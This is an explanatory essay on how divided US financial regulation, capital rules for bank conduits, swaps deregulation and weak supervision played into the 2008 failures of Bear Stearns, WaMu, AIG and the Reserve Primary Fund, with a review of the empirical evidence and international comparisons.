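In the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), the agencies accepted that a short-term guarantee carried credit risk, since a bank might have to buy assets from the conduit at the first sign of trouble. They had proposed a factor of 20 percent. In seven of the 13 letters they received, commenters called that too high, citing low past losses. One commenter warned that American banks would fall behind foreign competitors. The agencies settled on 10 percent, which they said examiners had found to be closer to the capital that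 banks set aside internally. They also required that eligible guarantees cover only assets that were less than 90 days overdue and, if rated, investment grade.

So the rule was slightly stricter than the one it replaced but far looser than the accounting change would have been. Some in the market had seen the previous year's proposal as a "relief package" for conduits, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*.

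Banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk, and the agencies refused to exempt conduits that appeared on the balance sheet. Large banks avoided this requirement by selling "expected loss notes". If a conduit has a 0.2 percent chance of default and would then lose half its assets, the expected loss on $100 is 10 cents. An investor who bought a note covering those 10 cents took on most of the expected loss, so the bank could keep the conduit off its balance sheet even though the bank would bear nearly all of a severe loss.

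### Who bore the losses

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, tested whether banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements or to pass risk to investors. They collected Moody's reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 and matched the sponsors with the accounts of 126 large American and European banks. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Conduits sponsored by commercial banks accounted for 74 percent of that amount, and liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of the total.

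These guarantees were supposed to lapse if the conduit's assets defaulted. But contracts defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as a rise in overdue payments, while the paper typically fell due within a month. Investors could therefore see trouble coming and demand repayment from the bank before the guarantee lapsed.

ABCP outstanding stayed flat from late 2001 to late 2004, while the rules were in doubt, and then grew quickly to $1.3 trillion by July 2007. That timing is weak evidence on its own, because the housing boom was increasing demand for credit in the same years. The comparison between banks is more persuasive. Banks with less equity relative to total assets had more conduits with liquidity guarantees. When the equity ratio was one standard deviation higher, conduit exposure relative to bank equity was about 10 percentage points lower, or 40 percent of the average.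 The study found no such relationship for "credit guarantees", which protected investors in almost the same way but required full capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

A bank's profit from a conduit also depended on the capital rule. The few banks that reported their conduit income earned about 10 cents a year on each $100 of assets. Acharya and colleagues assume that equity costs 5 percentage points more than short-term debt. Holding $8 of capital against a $100 loan on the balance sheet would therefore have cost 40 cents a year, leaving a loss of 30 cents. With $0.80 of capital, the cost would have been 4 cents and the profit 6 cents.

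When investors stopped renewing asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) in August 2007, the banks bore most of the losses. Between July 2007 and December 2008, no conduit with a liquidity or credit guarantee defaulted, and 97.5 percent of all ABCP was repaid in full. Defaults reached 7.4 percent where the issuer could delay repayment and 16.6 percent for structured investment vehicles, which had weaker guarantees. The size of the banks' losses is less certain because few banks disclosed them. The study estimates that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors roughly $2 billion to $5 billion, assuming that conduit assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value.

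This was regulatory arbitrage, but it did not depend on a jurisdictional gap. The American agencies had authority over the guarantees, discussed the risk openly and agreed on one rule. The largest single conduit in early 2007 belonged to HBOS, a British bank supervised by an integrated regulator, the Financial Services Authority. Not all shadow banking was of this kind. Pozsar and colleagues attribute the vehicles inside bank groups largely to the search for lower capital requirements, but see more gains from specialisation in the chains run by independent finance companies and securities firms.

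### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

By then one company could own most of the chain. The Federal Reserve had loosened the separation of banking from securities underwriting during the 1980s and 1990s, and in 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed the ban on common ownership of the two businesses. The act created the financial holding company, which could own insurers as well. In such a group, the bank made the loans, the securities firm packaged them into securities, and an asset manager ran the vehicle that bought those securities. The bank gave the vehicle a guarantee.

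The act made the Federal Reserve the supervisor of the parent but limited its power over subsidiaries that already had another regulator. The Federal Reserve had to rely "to the fullest extent possible" on the examinations of the SEC and the state insurance departments. It could examine a securities or insurance subsidiary itself only in certain cases, such as when it had reasonable cause to believe that the subsidiary posed a material risk to an affiliated bank. It could not set capital requirements for a subsidiary that met its own regulator's rules. If the Federal Reserve wanted an insurer or securities firm to put money into a troubled affiliated bank, that company's regulator could block the transfer.

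Supporters wanted to spare companies two sets of examiners. They also feared that investors would assume the government backed securities firms and insurers too if the central bank supervised them as it did banks. Many expected the combined groups to be safer, since profits from one business could cover losses in another. Pozsar and colleagues doubt this, because the businesses were successive stages in producing the same credit, so a frozen market would hurt all of them.

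The Federal Reserve kept considerable authority despite the limits. It could still examine the parent company, and the guarantees to conduits usually came from the bank, where bank examiners had full access. But the act weakened the Federal Reserve's ability to follow a risk through the whole group on its own initiative. The act also left the large independent investment banks outside Federal Reserve supervision, since they owned no ordinary commercial bank. Congress removed most of the limits on the Federal Reserve in 2010.

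### Brooksley Born and the swaps market

The AAA ratings in the chain often depended on someone's promise to cover losses, and by the 2000s that promise was frequently a credit default swap. The debate over whether to regulate swaps had come to a head in 1998, when most swaps involved interest rates or currencies. In a simple interest rate swap, one company pays a fixed 6 percent on a notional $10 million, which never changes hands, and receives a floating rate on the same amount. If the floating rate is 7 percent, the company gains $100,000 that year.

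Congress had not foreseen swaps when it passed the 1974 futures law, so there was a risk that a court would class them as illegal futures. In 1993 the CFTC used a new power from Congress to exempt swaps from most of the law. To be exempt, a swap had to be between institutions or other qualified parties, have terms that were not standardized, and not be traded on a common trading system. Bans on fraud and manipulation still applied. So did the ban on futures on single shares, because Congress had not let the CFTC waive it.

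On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, under Brooksley Born, asked the public whether this exemption still suited the market. Its announcement (CFTC, 1998) quoted Born as saying that changes in the market required a review. The CFTC's concept release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), reported that the notional value of outstanding interest rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion, up 154 percent in two and a half years. It estimated their market value at about 3 percent of that, or $860 billion. It also noted a series of large losses among users of derivatives, the growing standardization of some swaps, and proposals by firms for central systems to trade and clear them. The market was growing beyond the conditions of the exemption. The CFTC asked about registration, capital, sales practices and reporting, among other matters, but said that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and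 that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

The other financial regulators objected within hours, as the case study *Lessons Learned?* recounts. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt expressed "grave concerns" in their *Joint Statement* (1998). They questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction and feared that its inquiry would make the legal status of existing contracts less certain. That fear had some basis, because by asking how it should regulate swaps, the CFTC implied that they might be futures, and a party with a losing contract could try to use that in court.

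The opponents also feared that the market might move to London, according to notes of an April regulators' meeting published in *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* by POGO, a watchdog group. According to the same notes, Greenspan conceded that the futures law contained contradictions but did not think they justified steps that might undercut the financial system. Jim Leach, who chaired the House Banking Committee, argued that an agency founded mainly to oversee farm commodities knew less about finance than the three bodies opposing it, InvestmentNews reported.

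The dispute soon turned to the CFTC's existing powers. In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) told Leach's committee in July that a pending bill would stop the agency from acting even in a market emergency. Six days later, Born told the Senate Agriculture Committee that the Treasury's draft would do the same. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by a group of banks and securities firms. The near-collapse seemed to support Born's concern about hidden risk. But in October Congress barred the CFTC from writing new swap rules until the end of March 1999, and Born left office that June.

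### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

The chairmen of the two agriculture committees had meanwhile asked the President's Working Group, made up of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, to study the market. At a Senate hearing in 2000, the Senate committee's chairman cited the near collapse of the hedge fund and the concept release as reasons for the request.

By November 1999, when the group issued its unanimous report, the CFTC had a new chairman. The report recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between qualified parties from the futures law. The group reasoned that these parties could look after themselves, that the markets behind the swaps were hard to manipulate, and that most dealers belonged to corporate groups that already had a bank or securities regulator. It advised against excluding swaps on commodities in limited supply.

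Congress went further in December 2000, when it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act as part of a large spending bill. The act removed swaps on interest rates, currencies, credit and other financial measures from the CFTC's authority when qualified parties traded them privately. It also exempted many energy and metals contracts from most of the futures law. The SEC could still bring fraud cases over swaps based on securities, but it could neither require their registration nor write rules to prevent fraud in them. The act also overrode state gambling laws that a court might otherwise have applied to the swaps it covered.

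The change gave the market the legal certainty that dealers and the Treasury had wanted. It also removed a disputed power that the CFTC had largely chosen not to use, which left a gap in jurisdiction. Bank examiners could still review a bank's swaps, but only from that bank's side of each contract. By the end of 2007, outstanding credit default swaps had a notional value of more than $50 trillion. A company that was neither a bank nor a securities firm, such as the derivatives subsidiary of the insurer AIG, could sell them, and neither the CFTC nor the SEC could require it to hold capital or post collateral.

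## What failed in 2007 and 2008, and who had authority to act

The conduits failed first, in August 2007, when investors stopped renewing their commercial paper. Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five large independent investment banks, collapsed in March 2008, and the thrift IndyMac followed in July. Within eleven days in September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the government rescued AIG, the Reserve Primary Fund stopped paying its shareholders and regulators closed the thrift Washington Mutual. Each firm that failed in 2008 had a federal supervisor, but the supervisors differed widely in what they could see and what the law let them do.

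### Bear Stearns and the SEC's voluntary programme

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act had left the independent investment banks with no supervisor for the group as a whole. In 2004 the SEC offered to fill that role through its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A parent company that joined let the SEC oversee the entire group, including subsidiaries that no agency regulated. In return, the group's broker could use mathematical models to calculate its required capital, which generally lowered the requirement. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

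The investment banks also needed a group supervisor at home to avoid restrictions on their business in the European Union. The Federal Reserve could have filled that role if they had reorganized as bank holding companies. In January 2008, Federal Reserve staff asked firms why none of the investment banks had chosen this option. The main reason, according to Fortune's *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011), was that the Federal Reserve's supervision was more comprehensive than the alternatives.

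The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that the programme required each group to hold capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets and enough liquid assets to last a year without new unsecured loans. For Bear Stearns, the SEC set a minimum of $5 billion in liquid assets. About 13 SEC staff, in teams of three, monitored the firms, and seven others inspected them.

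The programme set no limit on leverage, the ratio of total assets to equity. Bear Stearns had a ratio of about 33 to 1, so a fall of roughly 3 percent in its assets' value would have wiped out its equity. It could still pass the capital test because the test weighted assets by risk. A firm with $100 of assets and $3 of capital meets a 10 percent requirement if the weighted assets total $30 or less.

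SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns had let its mortgage securities grow beyond its internal limits, and that its risk managers were short of staff and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. Yet they made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings, and the inspector general's expert found no evidence that they had pressed the firm to raise capital before March 2008. They acted as though they had no mandate to demand more capital while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent, although supervisors are supposed to intervene early under the international standards behind the SEC's programme.

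In early March 2008 Bear Stearns held about $21 billion in liquid assets, four times its required minimum. But the SEC's one-year liquidity test assumed that lenders would keep renewing loans against good collateral. In the week of 10 March they refused, even when the firm offered federal agency securities worth more than the loan. On 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Bear Stearns money through JPMorgan Chase, and two days later JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm.

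The SEC replied that no regulatory model for commercial or investment banks had accounted for a complete loss of secured lending. This is a serious defence, because a bank supervisor using the same standards could also have missed the danger. But in November 2006 Bear Stearns itself had begun to arrange committed secured loans and plan for a 60-day crisis. The SEC Office of Inspector General did not try to establish what caused the collapse, so its findings show that supervision was weak but do not prove that stronger supervision would have saved the firm.

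Until 2004, an SEC rule let brokers choose between a 15-to-1 limit on debt and a minimum capital requirement. Some critics blamed the SEC for abolishing the limit, but it applied to the broker, whereas the 33-to-1 figure is for the whole group.

By 21 September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had won approval to become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Days later, SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the agency's programme for supervising investment banks' parent companies and said that "voluntary regulation does not work", as American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* recorded. Congress had never given the SEC power to make a parent company join.

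### Washington Mutual, IndyMac and Countrywide

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau that Congress later abolished, had full legal power to examine Washington Mutual (WaMu) and order changes without its consent. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General found in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) that WaMu failed mainly because its managers pursued risky lending with loose standards and weak controls. OTS examiners criticized that lending repeatedly, yet rated the thrift satisfactory until 2008. They relied largely on WaMu's own system to track whether it had dealt with hundreds of their findings. In March 2008 OTS required WaMu's board to pass a resolution, but the resolution addressed only short-term liquidity, and OTS never took formal action over the weaknesses in lending and controls.

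OTS also depended on fees from the thrifts it supervised, and large thrifts brought in more income. OTS director John Reich once called WaMu his "biggest constituent", according to a Senate inquiry described in InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*.

The FDIC insured WaMu's deposits and could send in its own examiners, but an agreement among the agencies required it to ask OTS first. It also had to show that WaMu posed a high risk, which it could not do without the access it was requesting. The FDIC asked every year from 2005 to 2008, and OTS resisted. When OTS allowed more access, it restricted the FDIC's review of home loan files.

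The FDIC could not raise WaMu's insurance premiums on its own, because they depended on OTS ratings and on capital levels. It could have taken enforcement action itself, but in 2008 it decided against this because of the procedural steps involved. Depositors were already withdrawing large sums when OTS accepted the FDIC's lower rating of WaMu. Seven days later, on 25 September, OTS closed the thrift, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan at no cost to the insurance fund.

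IndyMac was much smaller but cost the FDIC far more, using up 24 percent of the insurance fund's balance. OTS was its main supervisor too. The Treasury's inspector general later reported that an OTS regional director had let IndyMac count $18 million it received in May 2008 toward its capital at the end of March, which kept it in the "well capitalized" category.

In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed supervisors by converting its national bank into a federal savings bank. OTS took over supervision of the bank from the OCC and of the parent company from the Federal Reserve. Countrywide had a business reason to switch, since OTS specialized in home lenders, but OTS also had a reputation for lighter supervision and stood to gain a large fee. Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before the switch, so the new charter cannot explain most of its losses.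 Bank of America agreed to buy the company in January 2008.

### AIG and the thrift supervisor

AIG was a group of insurance companies with $1 trillion in assets. It also owned a thrift with $1.1 billion in assets, about 0.1 percent of the total, and owning it made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) the parent company's supervisor. The danger came from a different subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps on securities backed largely by subprime mortgages. It had $80 billion of these swaps outstanding when it stopped writing new ones in December 2005.

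The swaps covered losses on the safest layer of each deal, so AIG expected to pay for defaults only in extreme conditions. But many contracts also required it to post collateral when the securities fell in price or when rating agencies downgraded AIG. If $80 billion of securities lost a quarter of their value, buyers could demand up to $20 billion in cash collateral, depending on the contract, before AIG owed anything for defaults.

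AIG's insurance companies were also exposed to mortgages. They lent out securities for cash, which they had to repay or renew about every two weeks, and invested much of it in much longer-term mortgage securities. State insurance regulators had authority over this lending and were working with AIG to reduce the exposure, but they could not regulate the swaps.

How much OTS could have done about the swaps is disputed. Its regional director told a congressional panel that holding company law was meant to protect the thrift, not the parent or the financial system (Finn (2010), in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, rejected this defence. *September 2008*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, recounts that OTS had persuaded the European Union to accept it as the supervisor of the whole AIG group.

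OTS also examined AIG Financial Products, though Reich told the FCIC that an agency like his overseeing all of AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant". In March 2006 OTS told AIG's board about weaknesses in the subsidiary's stress tests and risk management, and in early 2007 it advised the company to revisit the assumptions in its models. In July 2007, after a limited review, OTS judged the risk in the swaps too small to measure. Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral a week later. OTS put off a full review until September 2008.

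OTS appears to have had enough authority to ask for the facts and press AIG to prepare for collateral calls. Earlier action would have helped more, because by 2006 AIG had already written the swaps and could only hedge them or raise cash. It is less certain that OTS could have forced the subsidiary to hold more capital. The CFTC and the SEC could not have done so, because Congress had exempted these swaps from their rules in 2000.

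On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, and new collateral demands exceeded the cash it could raise. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* reports that the government committed up to $182.3 billion and that the amount paid out peaked at $141.8 billion in April 2009. AIG later repaid all the Federal Reserve's loans.

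### The run on the Reserve Primary Fund

The first money market fund, by then called the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt when Lehman announced its bankruptcy. The SEC's *Memorandum of Law* in the later court case puts this at about 1.2 percent of the fund's assets. A loss of that size would have mattered little in an ordinary mutual fund, but this fund redeemed its shares at a fixed price of $1.

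Suppose the fund has 100 shares and $100 of assets, of which $1.20 becomes worthless. If holders of 60 shares leave first and receive $1 each, $38.80 remains for the other 40 shares, or 97 cents a share. In general, if a fraction l of the assets is lost and a fraction f of the shares leaves at $1, each remaining share is worth

(1 − l − f)/(1 − f) = 1 − l/(1 − f).

The loss per remaining share grows as more holders leave.

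The Reserve Primary Fund had $62.5 billion in assets (Gardephe 2009, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Reserve Management Company, Inc. et al*). On the morning of 15 September 2008, its trustees valued its Lehman debt at 80 percent of face value, although traders were paying around a third. At the trustees' valuation, the loss was $157 million, or 0.25 percent of assets, and the fund could still round its share price up to $1. It could do so only while its shares were worth at least 99.5 cents, and they would fall below that once investors had redeemed about half of them at full price.

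By 3:45 the next afternoon, shareholders had asked to withdraw $40 billion, or 64 percent of the fund. The trustees cut the value of the Lehman debt to zero at 4 p.m. The formula then gives 96.5 cents a share, and the fund announced 97 cents.

Most of those requests went unpaid. The fund's custodian bank stopped paying on the first morning, and Gardephe wrote in a later opinion that only about $10.7 billion had been paid out by the following day. At the SEC's request, the court ordered the fund to divide the remaining money equally among the unpaid shareholders. The SEC announced in 2010 that these shareholders would have recovered more than 98 cents on the dollar. It had also accused Bruce Bent and his son, who ran the fund, of misleading investors during the run, but a jury cleared both of fraud in 2012.

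The SEC had clear authority over the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, and had written the rule that allowed its fixed share price. The fund's holding of Lehman debt was well within the SEC's limit for a single issuer. Before 2008, the SEC could have required a floating share price or a reserve against losses, but once the run began it could not lend the fund money. As withdrawals spread to other money market funds, the Treasury, which did not regulate any of them, announced a temporary guarantee for such funds on 19 September 2008.

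### Repo or commercial paper

Economists disagree about which short-term market suffered the most damaging run. Gorton and Metrick, in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), pointed to repo. They studied haircuts, the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. At a haircut of 2 percent, a dealer needs $2 of its own money to hold $100 of securities. If the haircut rises to 20 percent, the dealer must find another $18 or sell $90 of the securities. Gorton and Metrick found that average haircuts on a group of securitised assets rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008.

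Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov measured lending in *Sizing Up Repo* (2014), using reports from money market funds and securities lenders. Repo against private asset-backed securities fell almost to zero, a drop of only $182 billion, while asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) shrank by about $350 billion in the last five months of 2007 alone. The fall in repo was still dangerous because it hit a few dealers especially hard.

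The two studies looked at different parts of the repo market. The haircuts that Gorton and Metrick reported came largely from trades among dealers, while the other study covered loans to dealers from cash investors. In *Who Ran on Repo?* (2012), Gorton and Metrick argued that most of the run came from foreign institutions, hedge funds and other lenders that official data did not cover well. They estimated that net repo lending to banks and dealers fell by about $1.3 trillion. That figure covers repo on all kinds of collateral, including Treasury securities, so it does not refute the finding of $182 billion. The evidence that ABCP had the larger run on private mortgage and consumer debt is stronger, because the data are more complete.

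Which regulator could have prevented the damage depends on whether it came mainly from asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) or from repo. Bank regulators could have required more capital for the guarantees behind ABCP, while the SEC could have made the investment banks rely less on repo.

The table sorts the cases by the powers agencies held before each failure. AIG and WaMu appear more than once because each had regulators with different powers.

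| Authority before the failure | Case | What agencies could do |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | AIG's credit default swaps | Neither the CFTC, the SEC nor the states could require capital or collateral for them |
| No authority | The repo market as a whole | Agencies supervised some borrowers and lenders, but none could set haircuts across the market |
| Divided authority | WaMu, as an insured bank | The FDIC bore the insurance risk but depended on OTS for access and ratings |
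| Divided authority | Countrywide | The company could replace the OCC and the Federal Reserve with OTS by changing its charter |
| Divided authority | Reserve Primary Fund | The SEC set the fund's rules; the Federal Reserve and the Treasury controlled emergency support |
| Authority held but not used | Bear Stearns | The SEC could press for more capital and fewer mortgage securities, though only because the firm had agreed to supervision |
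| Authority held but not used | WaMu and IndyMac, as thrifts | OTS could take formal action against unsafe lending and weak capital |
| Authority held but little used | AIG as a group | OTS could examine the swaps business and press the parent to prepare, but its power to impose capital was disputed |
| Authority held but not used | Bank-sponsored conduits | Bank regulators could require full capital for the guarantees but settled on a tenth of it |

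## Whether divided regulation caused the 2008 crisis

Critics of divided regulation argue that it let lenders make far more bad loans and left nobody able to stop the losses from spreading, though they don't claim that it caused the bad lending in the first place. Firms could move mortgage risk to whichever charter or legal form had the lightest rules, so an agency that tightened its rules mostly lost business to another agency or to the unregulated market. Agencies funded by fees, such as the OTS, had reason to go easy on firms that could leave. No agency was responsible for the whole chain from mortgage lender to money market fund.

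Economists can test parts of the argument that divided regulation caused the 2008 crisis. If it is right, agencies that apply the same rules should differ in strictness, banks should move towards the more lenient agencies, and countries with a single regulator should have done better in the crisis.

### What the Commission and its dissenters concluded

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions* call the crisis avoidable and cite widespread failures of regulation, along with excessive borrowing and poor corporate governance. The Commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reported in January 2011. Six of its ten members, all Democrats, endorsed the report, while three Republicans wrote a joint dissent and Peter Wallison dissented alone, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*.

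The majority did blame gaps in the oversight of shadow banking and privately traded derivatives, which it traced to thirty years of deregulation, as CU Times' *Panel Concludes That Financial Crisis Was Avoidable, Blames Government and Business* (2011) reported. But the majority rejected the view that regulators had been powerless. They had held "ample power in many arenas", it wrote in a passage reprinted by the finance blog Calculated Risk (2011). Its prime example, quoted in ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, was the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent standards for mortgage lending.

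The Federal Reserve's delay in regulating abusive mortgages counts against the argument that divided regulation caused the crisis. Since 1994 it had had the power to restrict abusive mortgage terms for every lender without another agency's help. It adopted broad rules only in July 2008, after lenders had made most of the bad loans.

The majority also criticised firms' freedom to pick their regulators, and argued that agencies without enough authority could have asked for more. That argument is hard to reconcile with the experience of Brooksley Born, whose agency lost its power over swaps after she asked whether it should use that power.

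*Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the joint dissent by Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten causes, including global capital flows and underpriced risk. In *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2011) described each of the ten as necessary and all ten together as sufficient. According to RTTNews' *Commission Cites "Widespread" Regulatory Failure As Cause Of Financial Crisis*, the dissenters rejected the idea that too little regulation had caused the crisis as "too simplistic". They also accused the majority of ignoring how global the crisis was. Banks also failed in Germany and Iceland, which had different rules and regulators, so a cause specific to the United States cannot explain those failures.

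Wallison blamed government housing policy, which he believed had inflated the housing bubble, chiefly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The majority replied that the two companies had followed Wall Street into subprime mortgages.

If either dissent is right, the number of American regulators mattered little. But the foreign failures don't settle the question, because a common shock could still have done more damage in a country whose regulators were badly organized. The Commission's documents and testimony could show what regulators did, but not what would have happened under another structure.

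### Two examiners for the same bank

Banks choose their charters, and a risky bank may choose a lenient supervisor, so simply comparing banks under strict and lenient regulators would mislead. A 1994 law made a better comparison possible. To spare state-chartered banks a state and a federal examination in the same year, it led the FDIC or the Federal Reserve to alternate examinations with the state's banking department, with one every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. Because the schedule determines which agency examines a bank, any consistent difference between their assessments should reflect the examiners rather than the bank's condition.

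*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings from these examinations between 1996 and 2010. The scale runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in extreme difficulty. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. Federal examiners also made 69 percent of the downgrades to 3 or worse, the level at which supervisors begin to have serious concerns. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The two groups differed most on the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

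The banks also reported more capital, more overdue loans and lower profits during a federal turn, although their lending grew no more slowly. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the difference in strictness may be larger than the ratings suggest.

Whether the extra strictness did any good is less clear. More banks failed in states where the difference between the two sets of examiners was wide. For an individual bank, a difference one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40 percent higher chance of a later rating of 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that lenient examiners delayed corrective action, but they acknowledge that the differences were not random. A recession could cause both bank failures and leniency in a state, and local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they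 tested. They found that limited budgets and staffing also contributed, but found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in the industry.

*Inconsistent Regulators* stated in draft that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but the abstract of the version published in 2014 says only that it "may" do so. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, sent formal comments on an early version to the four economists who wrote it. State officials also complained that two of the four worked at Federal Reserve banks, since the Federal Reserve was one of the agencies the paper compared.

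The kind of bank studied is a bigger limitation for understanding the 2008 crisis. Only banks rated 1 or 2 could enter the rotation. In 1996, those under the Federal Reserve averaged $160 million in assets, and those under the FDIC averaged $95 million. No investment banks, insurers or money market funds took part. The study is good evidence that regulators can apply the same rules differently, but it provides little evidence about Lehman or AIG.

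This evidence does not clearly favour a merger either. Agarwal and colleagues also found that after the rotation replaced examinations by both agencies, the state-chartered banks received better ratings and held slightly less capital, compared with similar national banks and thrifts. Supervision was apparently stricter when two regulators examined a bank at once than when they took turns.

### Banks that changed supervisor

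The rotation takes away a bank's choice of examiner, so it cannot show whether banks seek out a lenient one. The economist Richard Rosen studied banks that changed regulators between 1970 and 2003. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) summarises his results, reporting that most of the early switches followed new banking policies, such as looser limits on interstate banking, and that the main reason later was a merger with a bank under a different charter. The banks that switched tended to have less than $1 billion in assets.

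These motives are more ordinary than seeking lax supervision, though Rosen's data end before the worst of the mortgage lending. Countrywide looks more like a bank that wanted a lenient regulator. According to Agarwal and colleagues, who rely on the Commission's report, it switched regulators after the OCC had begun to scrutinize its property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve had criticized its option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due. They also found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how much its examiners differed from federal ones.

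A count of switches may also understate the problem. If an agency keeps a bank from leaving by softening its supervision, no switch appears in the data.

### The 2004 override of state lending laws

The most direct evidence that a regulator's decision contributed to the housing boom comes from a conflict between the OCC and the states. The federal mortgage law of 1994 restricted only loans with very high interest or fees, which made up about 1 percent of subprime home loans. From 1999, a number of states passed stricter laws against predatory practices such as charging exorbitant fees and lending without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. In January 2004, the OCC declared that state laws on loan terms did not bind national banks or their mortgage subsidiaries. State banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey them.

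Di Maggio and Kermani asked whether lending then grew faster in counties where national banks had made a large share of home loans in 2003. Such counties may differ from others in many ways. They therefore made the same comparison in states without predatory-lending laws, where the OCC's rule changed nothing, and subtracted the result. If H is the growth of lending in counties with a high national-bank share and L the growth in counties with a low one, the estimated effect is

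(H − L) in states with a law − (H − L) in states without one.

Suppose that in states with a law, lending grew by 30 percent in the high-share counties and 25 percent in the low-share counties, a difference of 5 percentage points. In the other states, it grew by 22 percent in the high-share counties and 28 percent in the low-share counties, a difference of −6 points. The effect is 5 − (−6) = 11 percentage points. Comparing counties only within the states with a law would have shown an effect of 5 points.

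In states with a law, the OCC's rule raised annual lending by an estimated 11 to 15 percent more in the tenth of counties with the highest national-bank share than in the tenth with the lowest. Each additional 10 percent of lending is estimated to have made house prices grow about 3.3 percentage points faster a year. The rate of serious arrears was about 30 percent lower during the boom, since easy credit and rising prices helped borrowers keep up their payments, but about 30 percent higher in the bust.

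Two checks support a causal interpretation. Counties with high and low national-bank shares followed similar trends before 2004, and high-share counties in states without predatory-lending laws showed no unusual change afterwards. Di Maggio and Kermani acknowledge that their results for the bust are weaker because no comparable rule change occurred in those years. They also estimate that the extra lending can explain 20 to 30 percent of the rise in house prices, but this aggregate estimate depends on assumptions that the county comparisons cannot test.

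Where national banks had a large market share, lenders outside the OCC's supervision responded to the competition by making more loans with interest-only payments, adjustable rates or deferred repayment, according to *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016). State predatory-lending laws did not restrict these features.

Both sides of the argument can use these results. Lenders in the same market worked under different rules, and those with looser rules expanded, as critics of divided regulation would expect. But the stricter rules existed only because the states had their own authority. A single federal regulator with the OCC's views would have had no state laws to override, and the riskier lending might have started earlier and spread to every lender.

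### Countries with other structures

Britain had an integrated regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), of the kind that critics of the American system wanted. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender supervised by the FSA, got only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary depositors and raised most of the rest in the markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money, and in September depositors queued at its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalized the bank in February 2008.

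The FSA's internal review found that its supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers hard enough on the weakness of their business model. Weeks before the freeze, the FSA had also approved risk models that reduced the capital the bank needed. A gap in authority does not explain this failure. But Britain is an imperfect test of unified regulation, because the Bank of England held the power to lend in an emergency, and many critics blamed poor coordination between it and the FSA.

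No large bank failed in Canada or Australia during the crisis, though their regulatory structures differ. In Canada, one federal office supervises banks for solvency, while each province regulates securities. Australia uses the twin peaks model. The Netherlands had also adopted twin peaks, yet in October 2008 it nationalized the Dutch business of the banking group Fortis and put €10 billion into ING.

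Other differences may matter more. Canadian banks kept most home loans on their own books and had to insure those with small down payments. Australia benefited from Chinese demand for its minerals, and its government guaranteed bank deposits and borrowing in October 2008. Canada also had a failure along a regulatory boundary when about C$32 billion of asset-backed commercial paper from non-bank sponsors froze in August 2007. The federal supervisor did not oversee those sponsors, and the provinces had exempted the paper from their usual disclosure rules.

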